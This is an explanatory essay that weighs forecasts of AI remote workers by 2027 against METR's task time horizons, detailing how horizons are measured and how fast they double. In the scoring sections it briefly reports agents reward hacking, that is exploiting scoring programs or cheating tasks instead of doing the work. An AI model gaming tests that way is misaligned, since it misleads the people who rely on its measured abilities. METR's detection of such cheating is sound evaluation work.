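# AI agents' task time horizons as a test of forecasts of drop-in remote workers by 2027

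## The forecast of a drop-in remote worker by 2027

A drop-in remote worker is an AI system that a company could onboard like a new remote employee and that would then carry out projects with the ordinary tools of the job. Two widely read narratives forecast such systems for about 2027. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay "Situational Awareness" in June 2024, and the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published the scenario "AI 2027" in April 2025.

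Both forecasts concern agents, which are language models that run in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that they can take many steps towards a goal without a person prompting each one. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tests agents on tasks, mostly in software, and measures each task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. It uses the results to calculate each model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks that the agent completes at a given success rate, such as 50%.

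### Aschenbrenner's remote worker

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024. By his account, it did so because he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document, which the company regarded as a leak. He then launched an investment fund for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive work) alongside the 165-page essay, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. He therefore wrote with recent inside knowledge of a leading laboratory and a financial interest in being right.

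*From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of *Situational Awareness*, describes a remote worker that joins a company and goes through onboarding like a human hire. The system messages colleagues on Slack, uses the company's software and submits code changes for review. Given a big project, it does the equivalent of "a human going away for weeks to independently complete the project". The standard is therefore weeks of skilled work without supervision, though the chapter gives no success rate for it.

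He thought three things separated the chatbots of 2024 from this worker. The first was onboarding. He compared GPT-4 to a clever hire who arrived five minutes ago and has read none of the company's documents, messages or code. He expected that models able to take in very long texts could catch up as a new colleague does. The second was test-time compute, the computing power a model uses while working on a task rather than during training. The third was using a computer as a person does, including video calls, email and shared documents, which he thought was the most straightforward of the three. He guessed that the base model might not have to be much better than GPT-4.

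The 2027 date comes from Aschenbrenner's extrapolation of effective compute, which combines the computing power used to train a model with the efficiency of the algorithms. A method that reaches the same performance with a tenth of the computation counts as a tenfold increase. He estimates that each component has grown over the long run by about half an order of magnitude, or a factor of three, a year. Effective compute grew by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, and he likens the models' improvement to the difference between a preschooler and a smart high-school pupil. For the four years after GPT-4, he expects two to three orders of magnitude from computing power and one to three from algorithms. His best guess for the total is about five, a factor of 100,000, which would bring a second jump of similar size by the end of 2027. This guess leans towards the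 optimistic end of his own inputs. The long-run rates give four orders of magnitude in four years. Reaching five would require either the three from computing power that he calls plausible, rather than the two he calls very likely, or faster algorithmic progress than he expects.

More effective compute makes a model more capable, but it doesn't turn a chatbot into an agent. Aschenbrenner attributes that step to "unhobbling", the removal of limits on how a model can apply what it has learned, for example by letting it reason step by step or giving it tools. He cites early results from METR's agent tasks, on which the raw GPT-4 model scored 5%, the version that OpenAI released scored 20%, and the same model with further training, better tools and supporting software scored nearly 40%. He concedes that unhobbling is the hardest of his three drivers to quantify, yet the remote worker depends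 on it more than on the other two.

### Tokens and working time

Aschenbrenner's discussion of test-time compute contains an early form of a time horizon. He treats each token, the short unit of text that a language model produces, as a word in a person's internal monologue. He assumes a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute and works 40 hours a week, so an hour of thought is 6,000 tokens and a working week is 240,000.

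| Tokens a model can use on one problem | Equivalent human working time | Increase over ChatGPT in mid-2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | A few minutes | None |
| Thousands | Half an hour | 10 times |
| Tens of thousands | Half a working day | 100 times |
| Hundreds of thousands | A working week | 1,000 times |
| Millions | Several months | 10,000 times |

In mid-2024 he placed ChatGPT in the top row, because models lost the thread or got stuck when they reasoned for longer. A worker that could work independently for weeks would belong between the last two rows. To estimate the gain from longer reasoning, he borrows a result from the board game Hex, where Jones found in 2021 that about 1.2 orders of magnitude more computation during play could replace one order of magnitude in training. If language models behaved similarly, four orders of magnitude of test-time compute would equal about three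 of training compute, roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. In the main text he suggests that a small amount of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) might teach a model to plan and to correct its mistakes. In a more cautious footnote, he says the internet has very little text recording a month of someone's reasoning on a project, so models will need a new kind of training to learn this skill.

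Aschenbrenner's table and METR's time horizon both use human working time as their scale, but they measure different things. The table converts the length of a model's reasoning into human time, while METR gives agents tasks that take humans a known time and checks whether they complete them. A model can write a million tokens and still fail, and the table doesn't show whether it succeeds. Later evidence supports the order of the table's rows. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that tasks that take a skilled person longer also demand more compute, and that newer models gain disproportionately from additional compute. Neither finding supports the table's conversion rate of 100 tokens a minute.

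Aschenbrenner's confidence in the forecast varies across the chapter. He calls it "strikingly plausible" that models will do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027, and later writes that the world is on course for AGI by that year. He also acknowledges that the error bars are large. Developers could run out of training data, unhobbling could stop at expert chatbots, and the long trend lines could break.

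The scope of the forecast also shifts. At one point, AGI means a system that could do Aschenbrenner's own job or his friends' jobs, meaning the work of AI researchers and engineers. Elsewhere, Situational Awareness extends the forecast to basically all cognitive jobs, meaning every job that people could do remotely. A test on software tasks is direct evidence only about the first, much narrower claim.

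### The cheap remote worker in "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a story, with dates, about OpenBrain, a fictional American company that leads the AI industry. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is another former OpenAI researcher. In the story, the agents of mid-2025 take instructions over workplace chat and sometimes save their users days of coding, but they are unreliable. By early 2026, OpenBrain's Agent-1 solves well-specified coding problems very quickly but fails at simple long tasks, such as playing an unfamiliar video game. *AI 2027* compares it to a scatterbrained employee who does well under careful management. In late 2026, a cheaper version throws the job market for junior software engineers into turmoil. In March 2027, OpenBrain develops Agent-3, which codes better than any human, and keeps it in-house.

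The remote worker arrives in the chapter for July 2027, "The Cheap Remote Worker". Rival companies have released systems close to the automated coder that OpenBrain had in January. OpenBrain responds by announcing that it has achieved AGI and selling Agent-3-mini to the public. Agent-3-mini is distilled from Agent-3, meaning it is a smaller model that reproduces much of the larger one's ability, and it costs a tenth as much to run. It is still better than the typical OpenBrain employee and is very useful for remote jobs. Companies have almost stopped hiring new programmers, while consultants who help businesses integrate AI are busier than ever. Almost every white-collar profession has several credible start-ups promising to disrupt it, and sceptics still point to things that Agent-3-mini cannot do.

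The chapter has no counterpart to Aschenbrenner's list of abilities. It explicitly compares the system only with the staff of an AI company. For other professions, it describes start-ups and their promises, but no work that the system completes. Aschenbrenner expects a general worker to come from a better model plus unhobbling, whereas in the scenario OpenBrain first automates its own coding and much of its research. This speeds up the development of further models, and the worker sold to the public is a by-product. The July date therefore depends on this feedback as well as the continuation of existing trends.

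AI 2027 hedged its date at publication and called much of the scenario guesswork. Its website explained that the forecast through 2026 relied heavily on extrapolating straight lines and was much better grounded than what followed, and that the improvement it described during 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster. In a November 2025 note, its authors added that 2027 had been their modal year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later. The mode is the single most likely year, and the median is the year by which a forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. A forecast with a long tail of late dates has a median after its mode, so a person can think that 2027 is the most likely single year for AGI and also that AGI will probably not arrive by the end of it.

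Part of the gap comes from the time it took to write the scenario. In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland said the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the group started writing. He also said that a detailed story is less likely to come true than a vague one but gives people specific hypotheses to examine. The authors have since revised their forecasts, and in July 2025 they pushed back their median date for a superhuman coder by a year and a half. A remote worker that arrived in 2029 would contradict the scenario but be compatible with what its authors believed.

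### Ability, sale and replacement

Readers of these forecasts often treat three claims as one: that an AI system can do the work of a remote employee, that a company markets an AI system for that work, and that employers use AI systems where they used to employ people. Evidence for one of these claims is weak evidence for the others.

A product launch shows that a company expects buyers, but it doesn't show how much of a job the product can finish. Forkast, a trade news site, presented OpenAI's ChatGPT Work as a new way to move work from human contractors to autonomous agents. The supporting figures came from customers, including the airline Virgin Atlantic, which claimed to have cut a competitor analysis from weeks to hours, and Forkast noted that nobody had independently verified them. Miessler (2026), in *I Think AGI Just Happened*, defines AGI as a system that can replace an average knowledge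 worker. He took the launch of Anthropic's Claude Tag as its probable arrival, though he remarked that the news was an integration and not a new model. Benchmarks can test ability directly. On the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of online freelance projects, the success rate of AI systems rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, as Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 464*.

AI's ability to do a job is also easily confused with its replacing the people who do it. In a discussion on the blog Astral Codex Ten, one participant gave a 25% chance that AI "intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge work jobs" would exist by 2027. The replies turned to a bet on unemployment among graduates, and one commenter restated the claim as a prediction that AI would replace 90% of knowledge-work positions. The original statement doesn't imply that, because employers may be slow to adopt a capable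 system, the law may require a person in the role, or the same staff may simply produce more. Aschenbrenner expected that regulation or social choices could slow the spread of AI in medicine and law. Employers can also cut hiring before AI is able to do the work, because they expect it to be able to soon.

Aschenbrenner's passage on remote workers is mainly a claim about ability. The July 2027 chapter of AI 2027 describes a system better than OpenBrain's typical employee, but also a public release and a halt in the hiring of programmers. Time horizons are evidence only about ability.

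### The argument from time horizons

Aschenbrenner wrote nine months before METR published its first time horizons. Kokotajlo and colleagues had them, and used METR's trend as one input to their date for a superhuman coder. Both forecasts nevertheless describe systems that complete projects of a length which people measure in weeks or more, and this makes it possible to restate them on METR's scale. The argument from the measured trend to a remote worker by 2027 then has five premises:

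1. The time horizon measures the ability to do long work.
2. The time horizon doubles at a known pace.
3. That pace holds through 2027.
4. Some time horizon, at some reliability, amounts to a remote worker.
5. What holds for software tasks holds for remote work in general.

If agents' time horizon is now H₀, a remote worker needs a horizon of H₁, and the horizon doubles every D months, the wait is D × log₂(H₁ / H₀) months. As an illustration with round numbers, if agents can now do tasks of one working day (8 hours) and a remote worker must manage tasks of one working month (160 hours), the horizon must grow 20-fold, which is 4.3 doublings. That takes 17 months at four months per doubling and 35 months at eight. If the worker must instead manage tasks of a full working year, twelve times as long, the wait at the faster pace is only 14 months longer. A twelvefold mistake about the required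 length therefore moves the date about as much as a twofold mistake about the pace, so the forecast depends heavily on the two premises about pace.

The premise about measurement could be wrong even if METR's numbers are accurate. A task may take a person a week because it has many separate small steps or because each decision depends on all the earlier ones, and an agent could manage the first kind but not the second. Benchmark tasks with complete instructions also don't test onboarding, one of Aschenbrenner's three ingredients. He named most of the risks to the pace himself, above all a shortage of training data and a break in the trend lines.

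Neither forecast establishes how long a task horizon or how high a success rate would be enough. Aschenbrenner gives a length of weeks but no success rate. Kokotajlo and colleagues assume far longer horizons for their superhuman coder and acknowledge high uncertainty about the length it needs. An agent that completes month-long projects half the time is very useful to a manager who can easily tell good results from bad, but much less useful if checking them means redoing the work.

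The largest step is from software to remote work in general. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that software might come first because OpenBrain, in their scenario, concentrates on coding, has large codebases of its own to train on, and can easily get automatic feedback. "Research taste", the judgement of which experiments are worth running, lags behind because feedback takes longer and data are scarcer. Many remote jobs resemble research taste more than coding. Wiblin (2026), an interviewer who covers AI forecasting, lists the nature of the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in the field. In *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation where he works, describes a possible outcome in which AI never overcomes its difficulties with long, ill-defined work that is hard to verify, and remains a much improved tool.

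## How a task time horizon is measured

The first premise of the argument from time horizons is that they measure an agent's ability to do long work. To calculate a time horizon, METR chooses tasks, times skilled people on them, runs each agent on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes the procedure, which METR has kept while enlarging the set of tasks.

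METR wanted a scale that would work across many years of progress. The tasks in an ordinary benchmark are of roughly similar difficulty, so early models score near zero and later models score near 100%, after which the benchmark can't distinguish between them. In Filan's interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, recorded in September 2025, METR researcher David Rein said that people used to judge longer-term progress informally, by how much harder the newer benchmarks looked. Measuring tasks by how long they take a human puts them all on one scale, from the two-second tasks that GPT-2 could manage in 2019 to tasks that take a working day or more.

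### Choosing the tasks

METR's first task set, TH1, has 170 tasks from three collections. METR wrote 66 of them to represent single steps in a programmer's work. These take a person 1 to 30 seconds, and METR included them because the oldest models could do almost nothing longer. Another 97 come from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), METR's collection of problems in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take people between a minute and 30 hours. The remaining seven come from RE-Bench, a collection of machine-learning research problems that take about eight hours each.

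In one of the shortest tasks, the model sees four file names and picks the file most likely to contain a password. In a task that takes humans 56 minutes, the agent writes a Python script that converts data from one format to another, working out the conversion rules from example files. In a task that takes humans eight hours, the agent must make a program that tests trades on past data run 30 times faster by writing custom code for a graphics processor, without changing what the program does.

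Every HCAST task consists of instructions, starting files and a program that scores the result. METR designed the tasks to need little knowledge of any particular project, and had people complete each one at least once to confirm that the instructions were sufficient. It also wants each task to be a single piece of work that can't be trivially divided among several people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. This rule partly answers the worry that a week-long task might only be many short ones in a row.

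Almost all the longer tasks involve programming, and Rein gave three reasons for this. METR worries most about risks that depend on AI's skill in software, cybersecurity and AI research. Developers concentrate on these areas, so performance there shows what current training methods can achieve. A program can also check whether code works, but it is hard to write one that checks whether a short story is good. Rein accepted that developers' focus on software could make AI look more capable than it is in other fields.

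### Timing people

METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity who averaged about five years of relevant experience. They worked in the same computing environment as the agents, generally with the same instructions and tools, and METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. For the single-step tasks, METR's staff answered questions in a web application, because the usual set-up would have added several seconds or more to each timing.

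On HCAST tasks, people worked towards a fixed target score, and METR recorded how long they took. On RE-Bench tasks, people had eight hours to get the best score they could. METR therefore rates every RE-Bench task at eight hours and sets the pass mark at the average score of those who worked for between seven and nine hours. These people could use AI tools, which may have raised the pass mark.

METR averages the times of successful human attempts using the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n numbers. If one person finishes a task in one hour and another in four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary mean is two and a half. Completion times vary on a logarithmic scale, with some people taking several times as long as others, and the geometric mean reduces the influence of a single very slow person. Kwa and colleagues found that the geometric mean predicted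 the models' success better than the ordinary mean did.

METR doesn't count unsuccessful attempts towards a task's length. Rein said failures contain information about difficulty, but that METR would need many more people per task to use it. Kwa and colleagues add that people often failed for reasons that don't apply to models, such as boredom, an interruption or having the wrong expertise. The payment scheme also gave people a reason to guess, or to give up early and move on to a more profitable task.

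METR leaves out failed attempts when it rates a task's length, so if three people finish a task in two hours and three others give up after six, it rates the task at two hours. On many of the longest tasks, fewer than half of the attempts succeeded, so those tasks may be longer than METR rated them, which would make agents look weaker than they are. As a check, METR applied its method to the people who attempted the tasks and found a human time horizon of only about an hour and a half, although it had paid them for up to eight hours a task. Kwa and colleagues regard this figure as artificially low because the incentives caused so many of the failures.

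Filan raised a different problem with the scale. Multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand takes a couple of minutes, and solving a simple differential equation may take about as long for someone who knows how, yet the equation seems harder. Rein replied that METR wants to keep expertise out of the measure. Models could already answer olympiad questions that very few people can, while failing at ordinary errands with many steps, and he thought the time an informed person needs is closer to a measure of how many actions a task requires. He called this speculative, and some tasks don't fit it well. One of the hardest is to find two inputs that produce the same output from a modified version of MD5, an old algorithm for fingerprinting data, which depends more on knowing the published attacks than on taking many steps.

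### Running and scoring the agents

METR turns a model into an agent by adding a scaffold, software that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the output. METR adjusts the scaffold on a small separate set of tasks to avoid tuning the agent to the test. Each agent attempts every task several times because it can solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Kwa and colleagues ran about eight attempts per task, and METR now runs six, with a limit on tokens and time.

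The scoring program marks each run as a success or a failure. If a task has a continuous score, such as how much faster a program runs, METR sets a threshold that represents human performance. On HCAST, this is the same target the human testers had to reach. METR then looks for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the work. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious runs, and several human reviewers decide whether to change the score. Evaluating one model usually takes at least one to two weeks.

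### From success rates to a time horizon

METR now has a list of each agent's runs, with the result of each run and the time the task takes a human. It gives less weight to tasks that resemble each other. Each task in a family of n similar tasks, such as crosswords of different sizes, gets a weight of 1/√n, so a family of nine counts as much as three unrelated tasks.

The curve METR fits is a logistic regression, a standard way to relate a probability to another quantity. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, two statisticians who reanalysed METR's data, write it in a convenient form:

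log-odds of success = a − b × log₂(t)

Here t is the task's human time, in minutes in the example below. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. The constant a is the log-odds on a one-minute task, since log₂(1) is zero. The slope b is the amount by which the log-odds fall each time the human time doubles. METR estimates a and b separately for each agent.

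At the 50% horizon, success and failure are equally likely. The odds are 1 and the log-odds are 0, so a = b × log₂(t), which gives:

50% horizon = 2^(a/b)

At the 80% horizon the odds are 0.8/0.2 = 4, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. Setting the log-odds to 1.386 and solving for t gives:

80% horizon = 2^((a − 1.386)/b) = 50% horizon ÷ 2^(1.386/b)

The ratio between an agent's two horizons therefore depends only on its slope, and the two horizons together determine the whole success-duration curve. For Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, METR's estimates on TH1 were 289 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. The ratio is 10.7, or 3.42 doublings, so b = 1.386/3.42, or about 0.41, and a = b × log₂(289), or about 3.3. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, which changed its measurements somewhat, but the original estimates still illustrate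 the method.

| Human time of the task | Success rate on the curve for Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 95% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

The curve is flat, with each doubling of a task's length multiplying the odds of success by only about two-thirds. On this curve, an agent with a horizon of almost five hours would fail more than a quarter of one-hour tasks but complete over a fifth of tasks that take a person a full working week. TH1 has no tasks that long, so the last row is an extrapolation.

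Setting the success probability to 95% in the formula gives a horizon of about two minutes, and 99% gives about seven seconds. Neither figure is a sound measurement. TH1 has very few tasks near two minutes, because the single-step tasks stop at 30 seconds and most HCAST tasks take more than four minutes. The formula also assumes that each doubling of length makes a task harder by the same amount, and Nguyen and Fithian found that this assumption fails in the range that matters here. They refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks with a curve that could bend. Difficulty for AI hardly changed between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, though it rose almost linearly elsewhere. Where difficulty changes so little, a small error in the estimated success rate causes a large error in the horizon.

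Faulty tasks also distort horizons measured at high success rates. If the scoring program wrongly rejects correct answers on 5% of short tasks, even a perfect agent can't score above 95% on them, and its 99% horizon would be zero. The same defects have little effect on the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues therefore said they could not measure a 95% horizon with confidence, and METR publishes horizons only at 50% and 80%.

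### What the horizon does not mean

Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 289 minutes refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works on them. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, because they write code quickly, look up less and often need fewer attempts. An agent can also run for many hours on a problem that a person would solve in one, but this doesn't lengthen its time horizon.

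An agent also may not be able to do every task up to its horizon. METR examined GPT-5, whose horizon on TH1 was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results across runs on the rest. A manager therefore can't expect to get every two-hour job done by running the agent twice, because one run would be enough for some jobs and no number of runs would help with others.

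The horizon is also a poor measure of how many hours of labour an agent saves. METR's human times come from people new to a project, whom METR compares to new hires or freelancers. On issues from one of METR's own code repositories, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. One fix took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. An agent that makes this fix has done an 81-minute task on METR's scale, but it has saved the maintainer at most five minutes, before counting review, which took maintainers an average of three and a half minutes per solution.

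The agents' success rates on these issues were roughly what their time horizons would suggest if an issue's length is the time a contractor needs, but lower than expected if it is the time a maintainer needs. Contractors often struggled because they didn't know the project's tools, while the agents knew the tools but had difficulty with the wider context of a real codebase. One issue required simple comments in ten Python files. A maintainer needed less than five minutes for it, a contractor needed 93 minutes, and the agents failed in all of about 30 attempts.

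### The enlarged set, TH1.1

By late 2025, the best agents were solving most of TH1. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that METR needs both tasks a model can do and tasks it can't in order to estimate the model's horizon. In January 2026, METR released TH1.1, which has 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks from HCAST, removed 15, and revised the definition or human completion time of 53 others, often because the instructions were confusing or an agent could easily cheat the scoring. It also moved the tests from its own software to Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute.

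| | TH1 (March 2025) | TH1.1 (January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of these, timed with people | 6 | 5 |
| 50% horizon of GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| 50% horizon of GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

The new set more than doubled the number of long tasks, but METR timed people on only five of the 31, and the other 26 have estimated lengths. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of tasks in the whole set have an expert's estimate instead of a usable timing, compared with about 12% in TH1. METR relies on estimates because timing several skilled people for days on each task is expensive and many of them fail. The top of the scale, where the best models now score, therefore depends mostly on researchers' judgement of how long the work would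 take.

The revisions also changed models' scores by different amounts and in different directions, even though the agents had not changed. METR attributes most of the movement to the new tasks and to chance variation between runs. When it ran the old tasks on the new software, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon fell only from 289 to 270 minutes. METR acknowledges that it had no rigid rule for selecting tasks and that the new ones probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. A time horizon therefore depends on the task set as well as the agent, so horizons measured on different sets aren't strictly comparable.

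METR described TH1.1 as nearly saturated in its *February 2026 progress report*, and later marked all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next update, TH2, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), TH2 adds tasks that should take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended.

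### Witkin's objections and METR's answers

*Against the METR graph*, by Nathan Witkin in the AI publication Transformer, is the most detailed criticism of the method. Witkin thinks the data on how long humans take to do the tasks are so poor that nobody can draw meaningful conclusions from the benchmark. METR did not comment to Transformer before publication, but its paper and its answers to common questions address much of his criticism. METR has also published a January 2026 note by Thomas Kwa that responds to some misinterpretations of time horizons.

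Witkin first objects to who did the timed work. METR recruited 140 people for HCAST, mainly through its employees' professional networks. It used 286 successful attempts, about three per task, and often the same person supplied times for several tasks. He argues that so few people from one social circle can't represent software engineers in general, let alone humans. Rein said METR didn't want a random sample of the public because most people never do such work, and a time from someone with suitable expertise is easier to relate to real jobs. That justifies choosing professionals, but not drawing them from METR's own network or relying on about three completion times per task.

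Witkin also objects to how METR paid participants. They received $50 to $100 an hour, so slower workers earned more. METR also gave bonuses for succeeding and for being the fastest, and Witkin argues that a typical participant had little chance of winning the speed bonus. On a task that took people four hours on average, that bonus was worth four hours' pay, but only one person could win it. Someone who expected to lose had a reason to take longer. Kwa and colleagues describe an opposite pressure to guess quickly or give up early. These effects don't cancel, because METR discards the failed attempts of people who gave up but keeps the times of people who worked slowly and succeeded. Nobody has measured how much either effect changed the recorded times.

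METR says its human times probably overestimate how long an expert would need, and Witkin agrees. METR's reason is that professionals know much more about their projects. Witkin cites METR's review of 50 recordings, in which people doing tasks of 5 to 15 minutes spent 25% to 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. He also cites the contractors who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. This objection is valid for anyone who wants to translate a horizon into an experienced employee's hours.

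Witkin's third complaint is that the tasks are unrealistic. He cites differences from real work that Kwa and colleagues listed themselves: a program scores every task, no task involves working with others, few tasks limit resources or punish a single mistake, and the environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it. Kwa and colleagues also rated the tasks that take people a minute or longer on 16 such features of "messiness". No model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half, and Witkin thinks METR should have made this its main result. That figure isn't directly comparable with the roughly 50% that the best models scored on all of TH1, because it leaves out the 66 easiest tasks. Models did perform worse on messier tasks of the same length, but success rose at a similar pace on both halves. Kwa and colleagues therefore mainly defend the trend, and they concede that it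 could still be slower on the full range of engineers' work.

Memorisation is another problem for the TH1 results. About a third of HCAST's tasks have public solutions, which models may have seen in training. METR keeps most of the other tasks private. Success rates on recent issues from METR's own repository, which were free of this problem, were consistent with the main results, but that test covered only a handful of issues and three older models.

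Many people defend the graph by saying that errors in the human completion times would change its scale but not its growth rate. The growth rate affects a forecast's date far more than the scale does. When Kwa and colleagues extrapolated to tasks of one working month, halving the starting horizon delayed the date by 0.6 years, while a doubling time twice as long delayed it by 4.8 years.

Witkin replies that the errors could vary with task length. Specialists might be only a little faster than METR's contractors on short tasks but much faster on long ones. If they took half as long on one-hour tasks and a quarter as long on eight-hour tasks, measured growth in the horizon from one hour to eight would really be growth from 30 minutes to two hours. That is two doublings instead of three, so the true doubling time would be 50% longer than the measured one. He adds that the error ranges METR publishes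 with its trend don't reflect uncertainty in the human times. Kwa and colleagues separately tested random errors in the times, but a bias that grows with task length wouldn't average out the way independent random errors largely do.

The little evidence available suggests instead that contractors' times overstate the length of short tasks more than long ones. On the repository issues, contractors took 14 to 18 times as long as maintainers on the jobs that took maintainers five minutes, but only about five or six times as long on one that took maintainers 20 minutes. Reading instructions and learning the tools takes a roughly fixed amount of time, which makes up a larger share of short tasks. Correcting for it would shorten short tasks by a larger factor than long ones and make the measured growth faster. Kwa and colleagues found a shorter doubling time when they applied their method to SWE-bench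 Verified, a benchmark of real software fixes, than on their own tasks. People familiar with the code had estimated the SWE-bench times, and Kwa and colleagues suspected a similar effect.

But this comparison uses only four issues, and the contractor's solution to the 20-minute one was poor, so a proper fix would have taken longer. A commenter on Witkin's article suggested a better test: METR or another group could time a different sample of people with different incentives. This would be most useful for tasks of eight hours or more, where neither side has enough timings to show whether specialists would be much faster.

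## How fast the time horizon has doubled

METR estimates the doubling time by plotting each leading model's 50% horizon against its release date and fitting a straight line to the points. The horizons are on a logarithmic scale, so every doubling has the same height, and the doubling time is how long the line takes to rise by one doubling. The estimate depends on how well METR has measured each model, and on which models and tasks it includes.

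### The horizons since GPT-4

The table gives METR's 50% horizons on TH1.1 for some of the main models since GPT-4.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-4 (later version) | November 2023 | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 to 7.5 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3 to 10 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
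| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (evaluation) | At least 16 hours | Above the range METR trusts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 (METR's report) | 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours | Depends on how METR counts cheating |

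METR published the figures up to Claude Opus 4.5 in January 2026. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a correction METR made in March, and its interval is the one Lee found on METR's website in April.

Between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew about 200-fold in 35 months, doubling every four and a half months or so on average. For more than a year after GPT-4, it barely grew. Then OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. According to Lee, o1 reached about 40 minutes in December 2024, eight times GPT-4o's horizon seven months earlier.

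METR computes its intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples from its task families, tasks and runs and refitting the curve to each sample. For most models, the interval runs from about half the estimate to about twice the estimate. For Claude Opus 4.6, the top of the interval is 13 times the bottom, which is about 15 months of progress at four months per doubling.

### Start dates and task sets

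METR has published several doubling times, and they differ by more than a factor of two.

| Models in the fit | Task set | Doubling time | Interval | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | TH1 | 196 days | 162 to 223 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2019 to 2025 | TH1.1, with TH1 figures before 2023 | 196 days | – | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | TH1 | 165 days | 129 to 211 days | 4.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | TH1.1 | 131 days | 107 to 161 days | 7-fold |
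| Since 2024 | TH1 | 109 days | – | 10-fold |
| Since 2024 | TH1.1 | 89 days | – | 17-fold |
| November 2026 report | TH2 | 3.6 months (about 110 days) | – | 10-fold |

METR rounds the 196 days to seven months, though six and a half is closer. A one-hour horizon would grow to under four hours in a year on the long-run trend (first row) and to 17 hours on the trend since 2024 (sixth row).

The estimated doubling time depends on the start date because time horizons grew little between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The horizon rose from five minutes for GPT-4o to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released 18 months later. That is six doublings, or one every three months. Starting from the first GPT-4, released 14 months before GPT-4o, adds only half a doubling and raises the average to nearly five months. The shorter period is the better guide to the present pace if something lasting changed in 2024, but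 it overstates the pace if developers were partly making up for a slow year. It also has fewer data points. METR's TH1.1 series had only 11 leading models in January 2026, and the fit since 2024 leaves some of those out.

The estimated doubling time depends on the task set, even for the same models. GPT-5 was released 21 months after the November 2023 version of GPT-4, and its time horizon is four doublings longer on TH1 and nearly six longer on TH1.1. That gives a doubling time of a little over five months on TH1 and 3.6 months on TH1.1.

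The doubling time since 2023 shortened by a fifth in METR's new estimate, even though METR kept 155 of its original 170 tasks. The new figure lies inside the interval around the old one, but this is less reassuring than it seems, because METR's intervals describe how far an estimate might move if METR replaced all its tasks. The doubling time over the whole period since 2019 didn't change, partly because METR had not retested the models from before 2023 and reused their old values. The straight line fitted the combined series slightly less well.

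### Why the newest horizons are so uncertain

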